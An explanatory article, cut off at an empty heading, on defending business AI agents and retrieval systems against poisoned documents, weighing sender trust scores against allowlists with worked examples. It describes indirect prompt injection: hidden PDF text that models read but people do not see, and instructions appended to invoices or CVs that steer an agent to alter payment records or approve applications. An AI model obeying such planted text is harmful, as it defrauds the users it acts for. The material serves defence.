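# Scoring and Allowlisting the Sources of Documents Used by Business AI Systems

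## How outside documents enter business AI systems

Many businesses use AI systems to read documents written by outsiders, such as supplier invoices, contracts, bids, emails and web pages. These systems are built on large language models, which are programs that take in text and produce more text. Some systems only answer questions about the documents. Others, called agents, can also use tools, for example to send an email or change a payment record. In both cases, text from outside the company affects the answers employees get or the actions the software takes for them.

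An outsider can plant false facts or hidden instructions in the documents a business AI system reads. One response, familiar from email filtering, is to give each sender or source a trust score, a number that expresses how far the company relies on it, and to handle its documents accordingly. Another is to keep an allowlist of approved senders, domains, repositories or documents, and to refuse or flag everything else. How much either can help depends on the document pipeline, the steps by which a company receives a document, converts it to text, stores it, retrieves it and gives it to a model.

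### From the inbox to a proposed payment

Suppose a packaging supplier emails a furniture maker a PDF invoice for £18,400, with the supplier's bank details at the bottom. The furniture maker uses an AI agent to process its invoices. Microsoft sells one such agent, the Payables Agent for its Business Central accounting software, and its documentation is detailed enough to trace how the agent would handle the invoice.

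According to Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview*, the agent processes any email with a PDF attached that reaches the monitored mailbox, so anyone who has the address can send it a document. Microsoft recommends using a mailbox that vendors don't know about, so that employees look at each invoice before forwarding it, but leaves the choice to the customer.

An agent processing a vendor's PDF invoice passes it to a text-recognition service, which returns the vendor's name, the amounts, the dates and the line items. The sender controls everything in the file, including parts that never appear on the page. A PDF contains drawing commands, which determine what a person sees, and separate character data, which lets software search and copy the text. The PDF standard does not require the two to agree. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) identifies 25 ways they can differ.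 Some involve invisible text, while others leave every word visible but cause software to extract different words, or the same words in a different order. The page could show the vendor's usual account number while the model receives another.

Liu and Ming tested seven commercial AI services on 25 gaps between the visible page and the version extracted from it. Each service answered from the extracted version for 12 to 21 of the gaps. They counted a gap if it worked at least once in ten attempts, a lenient standard, but most of those that worked did so at least eight times. When they removed the manipulation from otherwise identical documents, none of 1,260 runs produced the false content.

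A service that works from an image of the page should resist most hidden text, and Microsoft describes its extraction step as optical character recognition, which works from an image. This protection may be incomplete. In one commercial web product, Liu and Ming found that the hidden version disappeared for short PDFs but came back for longer ones, possibly because the product switched methods. *PhantomLint* (2025) presents a tool that detects prompts hidden from visual inspection, with a very low false-alarm rate, though the safety filters that Liu and Ming tried caught only some kinds of hidden text. Users ordinarily never see the extracted text, so a clerk who opens the PDF and finds nothing odd may have checked a different version from the one the model received.

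The extracted text goes into a stored record, and the agent then looks for the vendor. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, it looks for exact matches on government registration numbers, compares names and addresses for similarity, and runs an AI-powered search of the vendor list and past transactions. These methods rely on details the sender wrote on the invoice, so an invoice bearing the packaging supplier's registration number would presumably match that supplier, whoever sent it. If nothing matches, a supervisor can tell the agent to create a new vendor. That record stays blocked until someone at the company approves it, which Microsoft says companies usually do by telephoning the vendor's finance department. An invoice that matches an existing supplier does not trigger this block.

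Stored documents also affect later work. Microsoft's agent uses a vendor's past invoices to draft new ones, and many other systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches stored passages relevant to a question and the model answers from them. As NVIDIA's *Mitigating Stored Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Applications* describes, the system converts the question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then finds stored passages with similar vectors, adds them to the question, and sends the combined text to the model. The user does not see the added text. If a clerk at the furniture maker asks about the packaging supplier's payment terms, that text might come from the signed contract or from an email that arrived this morning.

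Who can write to an AI system's document store depends on what the company puts in it. If the system indexes a user's email, for example, anyone who knows this can add text to the store by emailing that user. NVIDIA describes overly broad write access as a serious vulnerability that it commonly finds.

At the end of the path, Microsoft's agent produces a draft invoice, which a person must approve before it enters the accounts. The draft includes the agent's reasons for its suggestions but not its standing instructions, which Microsoft sets in code that users cannot see. The agent does not support purchase order matching or anomaly detection, so those checks fall largely to the person who approves the draft. Microsoft says it tested the agent with malicious invoice content but gives no results. Suppose the furniture maker's own agent can also propose a payment or a change to the supplier's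 bank details.

### False facts, obeyed instructions and biased judgements

A document can do harm simply because the system treats its contents as true. For example, an agent may copy a new account number from a fraudulent invoice into a proposed payment. The invoice contains no command, and the model has done what the company wanted by reading it and reporting what it says.

A document can also do harm because the model obeys it. A PDF invoice, for example, might contain text telling the model to alter the supplier's payment record or forward some correspondence. In this attack, called indirect prompt injection, someone places instructions in a document so that an AI model reading it acts on them against its user's wishes. Invoices suit this purpose rather well. *Render Before Reading*, a 2026 paper on defences, describes human attackers who appended their request to a plausible invoice,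 and attributes the method's success to the request's resemblance to ordinary follow-up work.

The remaining harm is a biased judgement. Suppose the furniture maker asks an AI system to compare bids from several packaging firms, and one bid contains text that raises its score. The company could end up with the wrong supplier even if the system calls no tools and states nothing false. The closest evidence comes from academic peer review, where studies summarised in *CrackedPDFs* (2026) found that hidden text can change the scores, decisions and written feedback that models generate.

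These harms need different defences. A filter that searches for commands will miss a false account number, and Liu and Ming's test documents contained claims and answers but no commands. A person who confirms each payment may notice a changed account, but is much less likely to notice that the winning bid should have come third.

A poisoned document is one that somebody planted or altered to cause a wrong answer or a harmful action. In a RAG system, it can stay in the store until someone asks a related question, and it can affect everyone who asks one. *IntraGuard* (2026) treats poisoned knowledge sources as an example of indirect prompt injection, but the two only partly overlap, because a poisoned document can cause harm with false information alone, such as a forged notice of new payment terms, without containing an instruction.

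Research on protecting RAG systems is plentiful but does not transfer easily to this setting. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 118 papers on such defences. The largest group of papers measured whether a system resists manipulation or attributes its answers to the right documents. Across all 118 papers, most evaluations used general question-answering datasets and attackers who did not adapt to the defence, whereas someone trying to divert £18,400 presumably would.

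### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Older software has a related weakness called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into something like a web form and the database runs them. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

Language models do not separate instructions from data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a model receives its developer's instructions and the outside document as one run of text and predicts what comes next. In his example, a job candidate hides an instruction in a CV telling a recruitment system that scores CVs to approve the application. Developers can train a model to favour their own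 instructions, mark the outside text as data or run a prompt injection detector on it. David C sees all of these as attempts to impose a distinction that the technology does not make, and he thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries can eliminate SQL injection.

NVIDIA's advice is more optimistic. It recommends the traditional methods of sanitising whatever enters the store, limiting its length and converting it to a fixed format. This seems right for some parts of an invoice, because a field that accepts only a number cannot carry an instruction, although the number may still be wrong. But the description of goods, the covering email and the contract all have to accept ordinary language, which can contain instructions, so David C's view seems stronger for those.

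Models don't always obey the instructions they find in documents. Some obey much more often than others, and training can lower the rate. David C argues that the risk will not reach zero, so designers should limit what the system can do when the model is fooled. He describes the model as an "inherently confusable" deputy, a component that someone without its privileges can trick into misusing them.

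### What a pass on an email check proves

If the text cannot be made safe, a natural alternative is to look at who sent it. Email already has three standard checks for this, together called sender authentication.

The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) lets the owner of a domain (the part of an email address after the @ sign) publish a list of the internet addresses from which it expects to send mail. The receiving server compares each message's origin with that list. Forwarded messages usually fail this check because they arrive from a different server, as the email consultancy Word to the Wise (2019) explains.

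DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) uses a cryptographic signature that the receiver verifies with a public key published by the signing domain. *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011) describes the signature as a way for a domain to claim "some responsibility" for a message. A valid signature shows that the signed content has not changed since signing, but not who wrote it or whether it is true.

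A fraudster can pass SPF and DKIM checks using his own domain and still put the supplier's domain in the visible "From" line. Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance (DMARC) addresses this by requiring the domain that passed SPF or DKIM to match the one in the "From" line, either exactly or as part of the same organisation's domain. The owner of the "From" domain can also ask receivers to quarantine or reject messages that fail, although receivers need not comply. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains these standards, published a revised version of DMARC in May 2026 (*IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification*, 2026).

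*Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, the revised standard edited by Herr and Levine, states that a DMARC pass shows only that the domain's owner authorised the use of the domain for that message. A pass makes no "explicit or implicit value assertion" about the message or the owner, and it does not validate the part of the address before the @ sign.

If the supplier that sends the packaging invoice uses DMARC, a stranger who forges its exact domain should fail the check. A stranger who registers a domain that differs by one letter can pass, because he owns that domain. Herr and Levine say that DMARC does not address such lookalike domains. A thief who has the password of the supplier's accounts clerk will also pass, because DMARC cannot distinguish him from the clerk when both send through a system that the supplier authorised. Slavin (2026), in *DMARC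 Passed. The Email Was Still an Attack*, reports that a ransom email sent through one company's own mail system passed all three checks in June 2026.

If an employee forwards the invoice to an internal mailbox, as Microsoft recommends, the forwarded email is a new message from the employee. Any check at that mailbox then applies to the furniture maker's own domain, and the result for the supplier's original email may be lost unless somebody records it earlier. Microsoft 365 gives a composite "pass" to a message that satisfies DMARC, but it may also give one because the sender has a safe history. A company that feeds this result into a trust score may therefore be counting the sender's reputation twice.

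### What it can mean to trust a sender

When the furniture maker calls the packaging firm a trusted supplier, it could mean that the invoice really comes from the supplier, a question of identity that sender authentication partly settles. It could also mean that the supplier is honest and would not knowingly overcharge, or that its security is good, so nobody else is likely to be using its accounts. Or it could mean that this invoice is accurate, with the right amount and bank details.

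Good evidence that a supplier is honest, accurate or secure is little help in judging the other two qualities. An honest supplier of twenty years' standing may have a weak email password. A supplier with excellent security may overcharge deliberately, or its clerk may type £81,400 instead of £18,400. A single trust score has to combine all three qualities somehow, and a high score based on years of prompt, correct invoices is mostly evidence of honesty and past accuracy, and little help in judging who has the clerk's password today.

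Proposals for what to do fall into four main groups. Advocates of scoring would rate senders and give documents from low-rated ones more scrutiny or fewer privileges. Advocates of allowlists would admit only documents from approved sources and refuse or flag the rest. A third group, which includes David C, would trust no outside document, whoever sent it, and would restrict what it can cause an agent to do. Others would check the claims instead of the sender, for example by comparing a new account number on an invoice with a record that the invoice's author could not have changed.

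People disagree about scoring and allowlisting on three questions. The first is whether a sender's record can predict that it will become dangerous. If it can't, scoring is much less useful, though a score might still help a company decide where to spend its checking time. The second is how much an attacker can do from inside a trusted supplier's account. This matters most for allowlists, because the attacker is then already on the list. The third is whether a trust label stays attached to a document through extraction and retrieval, reaches the model and changes what the model does. If not, the company will have to enforce the label in ordinary software outside the model.

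## The case for scoring senders

The best argument for scoring is that staff cannot check everything. Suppose the furniture maker receives 1,000 outside documents a month, and its staff have time to check 300 of them properly. Ten of the 1,000 are fraudulent: two of the 700 from established suppliers, four of the 200 from new suppliers, and four of the 100 from senders nobody recognises. If the staff choose 300 documents at random, those will include three of the frauds on average. If they check the 300 from new and unrecognised senders instead, those will include eight.

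These figures are invented, and the gain comes entirely from assuming that fraud is more common among unfamiliar senders. That seems a sensible default, since a company that has received forty correct invoices from one firm and none from another has some reason to read the second firm's invoice first. But the two frauds in the unchecked pile could easily be the expensive ones if established suppliers send the largest invoices.

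Companies already score senders to some extent. Email filters such as Microsoft 365's take account of a sender's past behaviour. Online marketplaces show buyers a rating for each seller. A clerk also scores senders when she approves a familiar firm's invoice at a glance and reads a stranger's line by line. Nobody else can see how she does it, but the company could at least debate a written score.

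### How companies rank suppliers now

Many companies also sort their suppliers into tiers. In its quick-start guide *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management (C-SCRM)*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tells organisations to sort suppliers into criticality levels and record the result. In a draft of the guide, NIST suggests basing the levels on how important the supplier is to the business, how sensitive its data is, and how much access it has to the organisation's systems.

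These criteria measure how much harm a supplier could cause, but are little help in judging how likely it is to cause any. If the packaging firm could halt the furniture maker's production by failing to deliver, it would rank as critical whether or not its invoices were honest. A company therefore can't reuse its supplier tiers as trust scores. If anything, a critical supplier's documents deserve more checking, because more depends on them.

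A second NIST guide, finalised in July 2026, comes closer to measuring likelihood. It covers due diligence, the research a company does on a supplier before signing a contract. NIST (2026) presents it as the minimum reasonable research, intended to give quick answers despite limited resources, so it rests on the same argument from scarcity. The research covers foreign ownership or influence, where the supplier's products and operations originate, its resilience, its basic security practices, and its own suppliers (Boyens, McWhite and Calloway, 2026). The guide is written for assessing suppliers of information and communications technology, but the method can apply to any supplier.

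The public draft of that guide, NIST (2024), explains in more detail how to turn research into a rating. Each organisation decides how much weight to give an incident's age, frequency and severity, and how much credit the supplier gets for preventing a repeat. It then develops a rating scheme to determine when a finding counts as a risk. For a past data breach, the draft suggests asking how long ago it happened, what the attackers took or disrupted, and what the supplier did afterwards. The draft also recommends looking for supplier credentials exposed in other companies' breaches.

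Research of this kind describes a supplier as it was on the day of the research. If a thief steals the accounts clerk's password the next morning, the file will look the same until someone updates it. NIST also leaves the weights and cut-offs to each organisation, so a company that wants a numerical score has to set them itself.

### The NIST trust algorithm

NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* describes how software could act on such a number. It covers access to a company's own systems. Each time a person or device requests a resource, such as a database, software decides whether to allow it. "Zero trust" here means that a request isn't trusted merely because it comes from inside the company's network. The software still estimates how much confidence to place in each requester, using a process that NIST calls a trust algorithm.

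The algorithm uses the request, a database of users and their privileges, a database of devices and their condition, the requirements of the resource, and outside intelligence about current threats. The company can set the weight of each input or choose a vendor's proprietary weights.

NIST describes two ways to combine the inputs. A criteria-based algorithm has a list of conditions and grants access only if the request meets all of them. A score-based algorithm multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and compares the total with a threshold for that resource. If the total is too low, the algorithm can reduce the requester's privileges instead of denying the request, for example by letting them read a file but not change it.

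This last idea applies well to documents. The furniture maker's agent could be allowed to summarise an invoice from a poorly rated sender but not to propose a payment from it. Each action could also have its own threshold. Drafting an invoice might need a modest score, while changing a supplier's bank details might need a score no sender could reach, so that every such change would go to a person.

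An algorithm can also evaluate each request alone or consider the requester's recent history. NIST calls these singular and contextual algorithms, and generally prefers the contextual kind. One of its examples is a human resources employee who normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day and suddenly opens more than 100. Each request may be within the employee's role, so a singular algorithm could miss a thief using the employee's account. For invoices, the equivalent might be a supplier that usually bills £2,000 and suddenly bills £18,400, or one that sends an invoice at three in the morning for the first time.

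A company can inspect its own laptops and see which software they run, but it usually knows nothing about the laptop on which a supplier's clerk prepared an invoice. The document version of the algorithm therefore has much poorer inputs. NIST also warns that even the original algorithm needs a tuning phase, in which administrators adjust the criteria or weights after finding that it refuses legitimate requests.

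### A constructed score

The following score is a constructed example. No product or study uses these weights, but they are simple enough to show how a score behaves:

score = 0.35 × identity + 0.30 × history + 0.20 × security rating + 0.15 × channel

Each input runs from 0 to 1. Identity is 1 if the company has confirmed which firm sent the document (for example, through a DMARC pass for a domain it has on file) and 0 otherwise. History reflects how many of the sender's past documents were good. The security rating comes from research on the supplier or from a commercial ratings firm. Channel is 1 for a document uploaded through the company's supplier portal and 0.5 for one that arrives by ordinary email.

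The agent automatically processes documents that score 0.8 or higher. A person inspects those that score from 0.5 to just below 0.8, and the company holds anything lower until someone identifies the sender.

| Sender | Identity | History | Security | Channel | Score | Handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established supplier | 1.0 | 0.917 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.915 | Automatic |
| New supplier | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.735 | Inspected |
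| Unidentified sender | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.225 | Held |

The ordering looks right, and the system reads the new supplier's invoice even though nobody at the company has dealt with that supplier before. A strict allowlist would have blocked the invoice.

The main weakness of a weighted sum is that a good result on one input can make up for a bad result on another. Suppose the established supplier normally uses the portal, but today's invoice comes by email. The score falls only to 0.84, so the agent still processes the invoice automatically. Or suppose the supplier's security rating falls from 0.7 to 0 after a serious breach. The score drops to 0.775, and the supplier's invoices move to inspection but no further. A criteria-based rule would handle both cases more strictly, for instance by accepting new bank details only through the portal, whatever the supplier's record.

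The scoring software should also use a supplier's record only after confirming that the document came from that supplier. If it matched senders by the details printed on an invoice, as Microsoft's agent does, a forger who emailed an invoice with the established supplier's registration number would get no points for identity but would inherit the supplier's history and security rating. He would score 0.49 instead of 0.225, just short of inspection.

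### How quickly a good record falls

The history input comes from a formula that Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed for rating traders in online commerce. Let r be the number of good documents a sender has supplied and s the number of bad ones. A sender with no record could be anything from always bad to always good, and the formula starts by treating every rate in between as equally likely. Each document then shifts the estimate. The result is a beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each rate is, with parameters r + 1 and s + 1. Its average is the estimated chance that the next document will be good:

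history = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

A sender with no record gets 1/2, which is why the new supplier got 0.5. A sender with seven good documents and one bad one gets 8/10, or 0.8. A sender with ten good documents and ten bad ones gets the same 0.5 as a sender with no record, so a company might want to consider the amount of evidence as well as the score.

Since senders change, Jøsang and Ismail add a forgetting factor that makes old evidence count for less. In this example the factor is 0.9, so the software multiplies both r and s by 0.9 before it adds each new document. Jøsang and Ismail point out that forgetting also limits how high a rating can go. If every document is good, r climbs towards 10 but never passes it, because at r = 10 the software removes one unit and adds one back. The established supplier's history of 11/12, or 0.917, is therefore the highest any sender can get, and a supplier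 with twenty years of correct invoices has the same history value as one with a few dozen.

Suppose the established supplier, with r = 10 and s = 0, starts sending bad documents, and the company detects each one before the next arrives. The first bad document lowers r to 9 and raises s to 1, so history falls to 10/12 and the score to 0.890. After n bad documents, r is 10 × 0.9ⁿ and r + s is still 10, so history is (10 × 0.9ⁿ + 1) / 12. The other three inputs still add 0.64 to the score.

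| Bad documents in a row | r | s | History | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 0.00 | 0.917 | 0.915 |
| 1 | 9.00 | 1.00 | 0.833 | 0.890 |
| 2 | 8.10 | 1.90 | 0.758 | 0.868 |
| 3 | 7.29 | 2.71 | 0.691 | 0.847 |
| 4 | 6.56 | 3.44 | 0.630 | 0.829 |
| 5 | 5.90 | 4.10 | 0.575 | 0.813 |
| 6 | 5.31 | 4.69 | 0.526 | 0.798 |

The supplier's score drops below 0.8 only after six detected bad documents in a row. The agent will have processed all six automatically, and a person inspects only the seventh. If each of the six was an invoice for £18,400, the total is £110,400. A single good document then brings the score back up to 0.810, and automatic processing resumes. No run of bad documents, however long, can push the score below 0.64, so the company would never hold this supplier's documents because of its history alone.

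Forgetting helps here, because without it a supplier with 100 good documents would have to send 88 bad ones to fall below 0.8. Stronger forgetting helps more, and with a factor of 0.5, one bad document is enough. But one good document then raises the supplier's score back to 0.828, so an honest supplier that makes occasional mistakes would keep moving in and out of inspection.

A company could also give some documents more weight than others. Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to feedback on high-value transactions, so that a trader cannot build a reputation on trivial ones. If a fraudulent £18,400 invoice counted as eight ordinary bad documents, that invoice alone would lower the established supplier's score to 0.798. Jøsang and Ismail also allow a transaction to count as partly good and partly bad, which would suit an honest invoice with a typing error.

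Value also matters because a sender can earn trust very easily under this score. The new supplier in the example starts at 0.735 and reaches 0.808 after two good documents. A fraudster who gets approved as a supplier could send two small, accurate invoices and then a large false one. Jøsang and Ismail describe a similar case on eBay, in which three men tried to sell a fake painting for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by rating each other favourably and making honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just before paying. Requiring a minimum number of documents, or a minimum total value, would make this approach slower and more costly, though a patient fraudster could still use it.

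### Suspending a sender after an incident

An advocate of scoring has a good reply to the six-document problem. As soon as the company confirms an incident such as fraud, it should suspend the supplier and hold all its documents, whatever the score. The formula then deals only with ordinary variation in quality. In NIST's terms, the company adds a criterion to a score-based algorithm, requiring that the sender have no open incident.

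This seems right to me as a design, and any serious scoring system should include it.

It cuts the number of detected bad documents needed from six to one. But detection comes only after the agent has processed that first document, and the company may not learn of the fraud until the real supplier asks why it hasn't been paid. Anything else the thief sends before then also goes through at 0.915.

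Undetected fraud also distorts the sender's record. If nobody complains about a document, the software will presumably count it as good, so a successful fraud raises the sender's score or keeps it at the maximum. The problem is worst for highly rated senders, because their documents get the least inspection, so their records contain the least evidence. A company can partly correct this by inspecting a random sample of the documents it would otherwise process automatically.

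Suspension also delays the supplier's genuine invoices, so someone has to decide when to lift it, perhaps after the supplier has changed its passwords and confirmed its bank details by telephone. If the company also resets the supplier's history to 0.5, the supplier returns with a score of 0.79 and its documents go to inspection. One good document then raises the score to 0.84, so a cautious company would set a longer probation by rule.

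### How thresholds set the workload

Using the scores in the first table, the 1,000 monthly documents from the start of this example divide into 700 at 0.915, 200 at 0.735 and 100 at 0.225. With thresholds of 0.8 and 0.5, staff inspect the 200 and deal with the 100, which are held. At six minutes each, these 300 documents take 30 hours of work, and they include eight of the ten invented frauds.

If the company lowers the upper threshold to 0.7, the new suppliers' documents go through automatically, the work falls to ten hours, and staff see only four of the frauds. If it raises the threshold to 0.92, nothing goes through automatically, the work rises to 100 hours, and all ten frauds reach a person, who might not notice them. Many companies would probably start with the hours their staff have and choose the threshold that fills them. That is a reasonable way to ration time, but it means that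 the 0.8 threshold reflects how much the company has time to check, and documents above it aren't necessarily safe.

Real scores would be more spread out than this, but perhaps not by much. An established supplier with a confirmed identity, a spotless record and access to the portal scores 0.775 before its security rating is counted. The rating adds at most 0.2, so all such suppliers fall between 0.775 and 0.975. If the threshold is also in that range, the security rating alone decides which of them get inspected. At a threshold of 0.9, for example, a supplier with a security rating of 0.63 passes and one with 0.62 does not. The company would then rely heavily on how well security ratings predict breaches, even though it gave the ratings only a fifth of the weight.

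Inspecting a random 5% of the 700 automatic documents adds only 35 documents, or three and a half hours, to the workload. Any particular fraud among the 700 has only a one-in-twenty chance of being sampled, so the main benefit is a more accurate record of how often established suppliers send bad documents.

### Ranking stored documents by source

Scores can also affect which documents a model reads. An ordinary RAG system ranks passages by their similarity to the question, regardless of who wrote them. For the clerk's question about payment terms, this morning's email might have a similarity of 0.9 and the signed contract only 0.6. Suppose the company multiplies each similarity by a score for the type of source, 0.95 for signed contracts and 0.5 for emails. The contract gets 0.57 and the email 0.45, so the contract ranks first.

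In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) tested this method on 120 health documents. They used their judgement to assign each type of source a fixed number, called a prior, ranging from 0.95 for peer-reviewed research and 0.90 for government documents to 0.40 for user-generated content and 0.30 for AI-generated text. For each of ten questions, the software retrieved the fifteen most similar documents, multiplied each document's similarity score by the prior for its source type, and kept the five with the highest results.

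Precision at five, the share of the top five documents that were relevant, averaged 48% without the priors and 72% with them. A document counted as relevant if it matched the topic of the question, so the improvement does not show that the documents were more accurate. The experiment also did not measure the answers a model would give from these documents.

The results for planted documents were much weaker. The researchers included ten documents with false or misleading medical claims, written to resemble the questions and labelled as user-generated or AI-generated. These filled 16 of the 50 top-five places (32%) without the priors and 14 (28%) with them. The number of planted documents in the top five fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two. Every question still had at least one.

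Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon suggest that penalizing low-rated sources can help a planted document rise in the ranking, because the priors also push down honest documents from those sources. For instance, a planted forum post with a prior of 0.40 can overtake an honest AI-written summary with a prior of 0.30. The method also only reorders what the search has found, so if the store contains few good documents on a topic, a planted one can keep its place even after a heavy penalty.

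The researchers acknowledge that this test was also fairly easy for the method, because the planted documents carried labels that marked them as low-quality. Documents with falsely elevated labels proved harder to suppress, and an attacker who can choose the label could avoid the penalty altogether. In a business system, the company's software therefore has to assign the label based on something the sender doesn't control, such as the folder where the legal department files signed contracts, and should give a document no credit for calling itself a signed contract.

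Ten questions are too few to settle much, and the researchers did no significance testing. They varied the priors on four of the questions. When they narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest priors to 0.25, precision rose only from 0.50 to 0.55, whereas gaps of 0.65 and 0.89 both raised it to 0.80. So the method seems to need a wide gap between priors to help much, and a wide gap is harmful when the priors are wrong. The system would then favor an out-of-date contract over an honest supplier's email announcing a real change of terms.

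### Estimating reliability from agreement

A company could avoid some of this guesswork by estimating each source's reliability from data. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system for this, Reliability-Aware RAG (RA-RAG). It compares sources with one another, on the assumption that a source that usually agrees with the others is usually right. The later reranking study still set its initial priors by hand, and its optional method for adjusting them required knowing the correct answers in advance.

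RA-RAG starts with a set of factual questions and has a model answer each one several times, using documents from a different source each time. At first every source has an equal vote, and the most common answer wins. The system then rates each source by the share of its answers that matched the winning ones, ignoring questions for which it gave no answer. It turns these ratings into voting weights and repeats the vote and the ratings until the weights settle. With N sources, a source with a rating of w gets a weight of N × w − 1, so a source that matches the winning answer only one time in N has no influence.

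In one example, the question was when the eighth season of a television series would start. Three of six sources had no answer, two said November 2018, and one said November 2017, which was correct. A simple majority vote chose 2018. RA-RAG had estimated the reliability of the two wrong sources at 0.26 and 0.32, and that of the correct one at 0.89. Its formula gives the two wrong votes a combined weight of about 1.5 and the correct vote a weight of about 4.3, so RA-RAG chose 2017.

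Hwang and colleagues ran most of their tests on artificial sources, built from public question-answering datasets with a known share of false documents. RA-RAG outperformed simple majority voting and ordinary RAG, and its advantage grew with the number of sources. They also estimated the reliability of two politicians and a social media account that posts breaking news, checking their claims against Google News. The estimates were 0.175, 0.539 and 0.660, compared with true values of 0.165, 0.606 and 0.738. RA-RAG judged individual claims by the news account less accurately than those by the politicians, because fewer other sources had covered the account's recent posts.

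That limitation is serious for invoices. Many outlets report what a politician said, but perhaps only the packaging supplier and its bank know the supplier's current account number. Hwang and colleagues say the method is hard to apply to specialised topics with few references, and a private debt between two companies is such a topic. The approach looks more useful for facts that several independent parties publish, such as commodity prices or a firm's registered address.

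Agreement is also good evidence only when the sources are independent. If several sources copy the same false claim, or one person controls them all, they can outvote the honest ones and raise each other's ratings, much as the eBay sellers did. RA-RAG held up well in tests where most of nine sources were usually wrong, but that is easier if the wrong sources give different wrong answers.

RA-RAG also estimates the reliability of sources before anyone uses the system, and needs periodic updates to detect changes. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that a reliable source could suddenly spread false information if someone hacked its account. They describe this as uncommon and suggest continuous updating as future work. Faster updates would help with a news account that posts many false claims in a day, because other sources would soon contradict it. They would help much less with a supplier's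 stolen mailbox, because the thief may need to send only one fraudulent invoice.

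## The case for admitting only approved sources

An allowlist replaces the score with a check of whether the sender is on the list. An attacker using a listed supplier's mailbox can still get documents accepted. But a stranger can no longer build up a high enough score for automatic processing by sending accurate documents, because nothing he sends can change the list.

The best argument for an allowlist is that admission doesn't depend on a document's text. An attacker can keep rewriting a document until it passes a filter that checks content, but rewriting won't help a sender who isn't on the list. The company also doesn't have to work out whether a sentence is an instruction or whether a claim is plausible.

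With an allowlist, the software also rejects domains that nobody at the company has heard of. A blocklist, which names senders already known to be bad, is always somewhat out of date because a fraudster can register a new domain for a few pounds.

Lists are easy to audit as well. An auditor can read one, ask who approved each entry, and see why the software refused a particular invoice. She would need the formula, the weights and the supplier's record to explain a score of 0.798.

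In the earlier example of 1,000 invented monthly documents, a list containing only the established suppliers would keep out eight of the ten frauds, along with 292 honest documents. Adding the new suppliers to the list would reduce these numbers to four frauds and 96 honest documents. Staff read nothing in either case, so the list hurts the company only by refusing honest documents.

How much an entry proves depends on what the company puts on the list.

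| Listed item | What the software matches | What a match proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender domain | The "From" domain, after a DMARC pass | The domain's owner authorised the message | Who wrote it and whether it is true |
| Internal repository | The site or folder holding the file | Someone with write access put the file there | Where that person got it |
| Web address | The domain of the page | The page came from that domain | Who wrote the page and who owns the domain now |
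| Document hash | A fingerprint of the file | The file is identical to the approved copy | Whether the approved copy was accurate |
| Signing key | The signature on the file | Someone with the key signed this exact file | Who has the key and whether the file is accurate |

### Sender domains

A list of approved sender domains is useful only if the mail really came from the domain it claims, so the software should require a DMARC pass first. Lookalike domains can pass DMARC, but the list blocks them because they aren't on it. Software that compares the names character by character also catches one-letter differences that a clerk might miss.

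Shared domains are harder to allowlist. A sole trader may send invoices from a webmail address, and a small firm may send them from an online accounting service's domain. Allowlisting either domain would admit everyone who uses that service, including any fraudster who opens an account. The company could list the trader's full address instead, but DMARC checks only the domain, so the company would rely on the provider to stop one customer from using another's address.

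An allowlist entry in a mail filter often makes the filter skip some of its checks, usually because the filter has been sending wanted mail to the spam folder. Mail providers warn against entries that skip malware and phishing checks. An entry is evidence of who the sender is, so it is a poor substitute for checks that examine the message itself. When a thief takes over a supplier's mailbox, the content checks may be the only ones that could still catch him, and the entry turns them off for the senders staff are least likely to question. If the filter matches the visible "From" address without requiring authentication, a forger doesn't even need the mailbox. A document pipeline should therefore require a source to be on the list in addition to running its other checks.

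### Approved repositories

Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search* documentation describes a list of allowed sites in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing and sharing company files. An administrator chooses up to 100 sites, ideally after checking who has access to each. When the restriction is on, company-wide searches by Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, cover only those sites.

Listing a hub site, which groups other sites together, also admits every site associated with it, and these don't count towards the limit of 100. In Microsoft's example, a human resources hub with eight associated sites takes up one place. An administrator who checks only the hub approves the other eight without checking them, so Microsoft tells administrators to check them all.

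Regardless of the list, Copilot can still use an employee's emails, chats, calendar and personal files, as well as files that the employee recently opened or that a colleague shared directly. If the clerk asks Copilot for the packaging supplier's bank details, the answer could come from an email that a fraudster sent her that morning. A company worried about poisoned documents would therefore have to address email first. The feature is meant to stop Copilot from showing employees files they shouldn't see, such as a budget on a site with carelessly set permissions, so the gap makes sense.

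Microsoft is also retiring the feature. According to a June notice from Microsoft (2026), customers have been unable to switch it on since 31 July 2026, and it will stop working after 31 January 2027. The recommended replacement, Restricted Content Discovery, hides the sites for which someone has turned it on, according to a July notice from Microsoft (2026). It is in effect a blocklist, so a site that an administrator forgets stays in Copilot's company-wide results, whereas the old setting keeps it out. Microsoft will not convert customers' existing lists, and it warns that restricted content may become discoverable if they do nothing.

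### Approved websites

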